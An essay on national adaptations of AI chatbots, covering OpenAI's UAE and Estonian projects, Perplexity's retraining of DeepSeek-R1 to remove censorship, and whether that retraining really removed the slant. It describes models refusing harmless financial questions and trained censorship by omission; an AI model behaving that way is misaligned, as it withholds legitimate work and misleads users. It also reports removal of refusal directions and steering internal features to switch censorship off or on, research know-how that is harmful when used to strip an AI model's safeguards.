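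The Model Spec has a gap here too. It includes a rule that no topic is off limits, illustrated with a question about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. But this rule is only a "guideline", and the consumer promise covers only rules above that level. The rule against misleading people by omission ranks higher and would probably still apply, though OpenAI could remove the doubt by moving the rule about off-limits topics above guideline level.

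Whether a notice can appear also depends on how the change is made. A filter that deletes a passage can trigger a message about the deletion, but if training has made the model less likely to mention a fact at all, there is no deleted passage to report.

### The Emirati version and other national projects

This last problem could arise in the United Arab Emirates. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the UAE government. This version would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would keep the global version, which would show notices where Emirati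 law prohibits content.

OpenAI's consumer promises don't seem to cover a version for government staff. The company's minimum rules would bar officials from using it for persecution or mass surveillance, but don't clearly rule out training it to follow a political line. This may be tolerable for civil servants, who already know their employer's views. It would be more troubling if they used the chatbot to write school materials or public advice, because readers would get the same line without knowing it came from a specially trained model.

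Most of OpenAI's other national projects seem to involve less change to the model. OpenAI (2026) lists Greece, Kazakhstan, Jordan and others in its education programme, and in November the company announced a partnership with Chile on civil servants' skills and local startups. Some customers in the UAE can now have their requests processed inside the country, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. This keeps their data in the UAE but gives the country no control over the answers. South Korea is mixing suppliers instead. The country's free national chatbot must use 50% domestic models, Stan (2026) reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*.

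Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of the facts given by a national version of ChatGPT with those given by the global one. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) suggests a method. It tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China and on ordinary political claims. Censorship would lower compliance mainly on the claims critical of China, while general caution about politics would lower it on both kinds. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the critical claims than on the ordinary ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83%) than with the ordinary ones (70%). A similar test for the UAE could use documented criticisms of its government.

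### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under Chinese rules that forbid public AI services from inciting people to split the country, among other things. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes R1's training to follow these rules from the filters DeepSeek put around the model in its official app, which interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive subjects. People who run R1 on their own computers avoid the filters, but the model they run has still been trained to follow the rules.

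Filters like these can affect people who aren't asking about politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 attempts at purely financial questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The refusals depended on both the model and the service hosting it.

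Perplexity set out to change the training. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* and *R1dacted* (2025) describe the main steps:

1. Experts identified about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise questions about those topics in several languages.
3. It used the classifier to collect 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let it train on their questions.
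4. It trained R1 further on these prompts, paired with answers it considered factual.

Perplexity named the retrained model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. It tested the model on more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and human reviewers and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the model's maths and reasoning remained on par with the original's.

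These tests can show that R1 1776 stopped dodging questions, but not that its new answers were balanced. A model that answered every question about Taiwan with the US government's official position would also get a perfect score for not evading. Perplexity calls the model's information "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the replacement answers came from. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which of its own judgements Perplexity trained into the model. Its published tests also didn't check whether the retraining changed unrelated behaviour, such as whether R1 1776 still refuses dangerous requests as often as R1 did.

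### What remained after retraining

Some of the old behaviour remained after retraining. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The ordinary copy resisted censorship, but a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, gave refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line.

This matters because many users can't run the original. The full R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. Even the smaller model needs about 140 gigabytes, or 35 if quantised to half a byte per parameter. A school that downloads a compressed copy should test that copy rather than rely on results for the uncompressed model.

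A model can also stop refusing without losing its political slant. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, from October 2026, studied models from which users had removed the internal direction associated with refusal, the reverse of the edit that made Yi-6B refuse more requests in Arabic. It found that the bias about Taiwan remained and still varied with the script. In one respect this is worse than visible censorship, because a user who would look elsewhere after a refusal may trust a fluent answer from an "uncensored" model.

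Whether a model appears censored can depend on how a test is worded. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses 31 true statements on eight subjects sensitive in China, and compares the probability a model gave each statement with the probability it gave false alternatives. A model with eight billion parameters strongly favoured the true statement that China used soldiers against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square, but favoured a falsehood over the statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. A test with only the first statement would have missed this. The researchers checked their facts against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources, so critics can at least dispute the choice of sources, which they can't do with Perplexity's training answers.

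### Who can undo a change

OpenAI decides how long a hosted model remains available. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch, and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. If the Estonian app follows a similar schedule, the model behind it could change more than once during the 12-month trial. The 19 criteria would help Estonians notice if a new model tutored worse, but keeping the old one would still require OpenAI's agreement.

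Central control also lets a locality benefit from corrections without doing anything. In June 2025 OpenAI began rolling back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because it had detected an increase in flagged content through its monitoring. A ministry using that version would not have needed to find the fault itself.

Nobody can withdraw R1 1776 from people who have downloaded it. Those users can refuse any later change, including one that would restore the censorship, but they also miss improvements. DeepSeek released a better version of R1 in May 2025, and Perplexity would have had to repeat its retraining and tests to make the same changes to that version. Similarly, if DeepSeek found that R1 gave dangerous medical advice and corrected it, the copies would keep giving that advice until someone fixed each of them.

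Keeping a copy therefore makes sense for a country that seriously disagrees with the provider's judgement and has enough skilled staff to maintain a model. Estonia's disagreement was about teaching style, and instructions were enough to resolve it. It still looked for alternatives. Riin Saadjärv of the education ministry told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that Estonia had negotiated with the French company Mistral, whose product was not ready, and would talk to any European supplier that met its criteria. A country that can credibly switch providers has some power over a hosted model even without a copy. Estonia has already got OpenAI and Google to agree by contract not to train their models on its students' data.

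### Whose values are in the floor

Estonia can negotiate over how ChatGPT is adapted locally, but OpenAI, a company in California, alone writes the minimum rules that every national version must follow. It decides what counts as persecution or manipulation, and other countries have no vote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that deciding what is "helpful and safe" is inherently value-laden. The company can also change the rules, and has revised the Model Spec several times since September 2025.

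The objection is strongest against the consumer rules. When a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, ChatGPT should by default describe the main views without taking a side, but if the question is about slavery, it should answer that slavery is wrong. Few people would object to either reply, but OpenAI has to decide which other questions resemble slavery and which resemble euthanasia. Many Catholics and many feminists would treat abortion like slavery, as a question with a clear answer, but they would give opposite answers.

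The minimum rules are easier to defend. Without them, a government could commission a version of ChatGPT that identifies dissidents from their messages or discourages a minority from voting. OpenAI's ban on persecution protects people whose own government won't protect them, even if that government calls the ban a foreign value.

A short list of prohibitions against grave abuses therefore seems justified even though one company wrote it, but the argument doesn't justify every default OpenAI prefers. Users also need evidence that the models obey the list. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and has released a set of tests to measure how closely they do. Outside researchers could run similar tests on each national version.

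Even a well-enforced floor limits only what a government can do with OpenAI's models. The owner of an open model's copy can remove any floor built into it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and reports tests of turning it down and up. Anyone with a copy could try the same, whether a dissident turning the feature down or a censor turning it up. OpenAI can't prevent that, but it can refuse to add such censorship to its own, more capable models.
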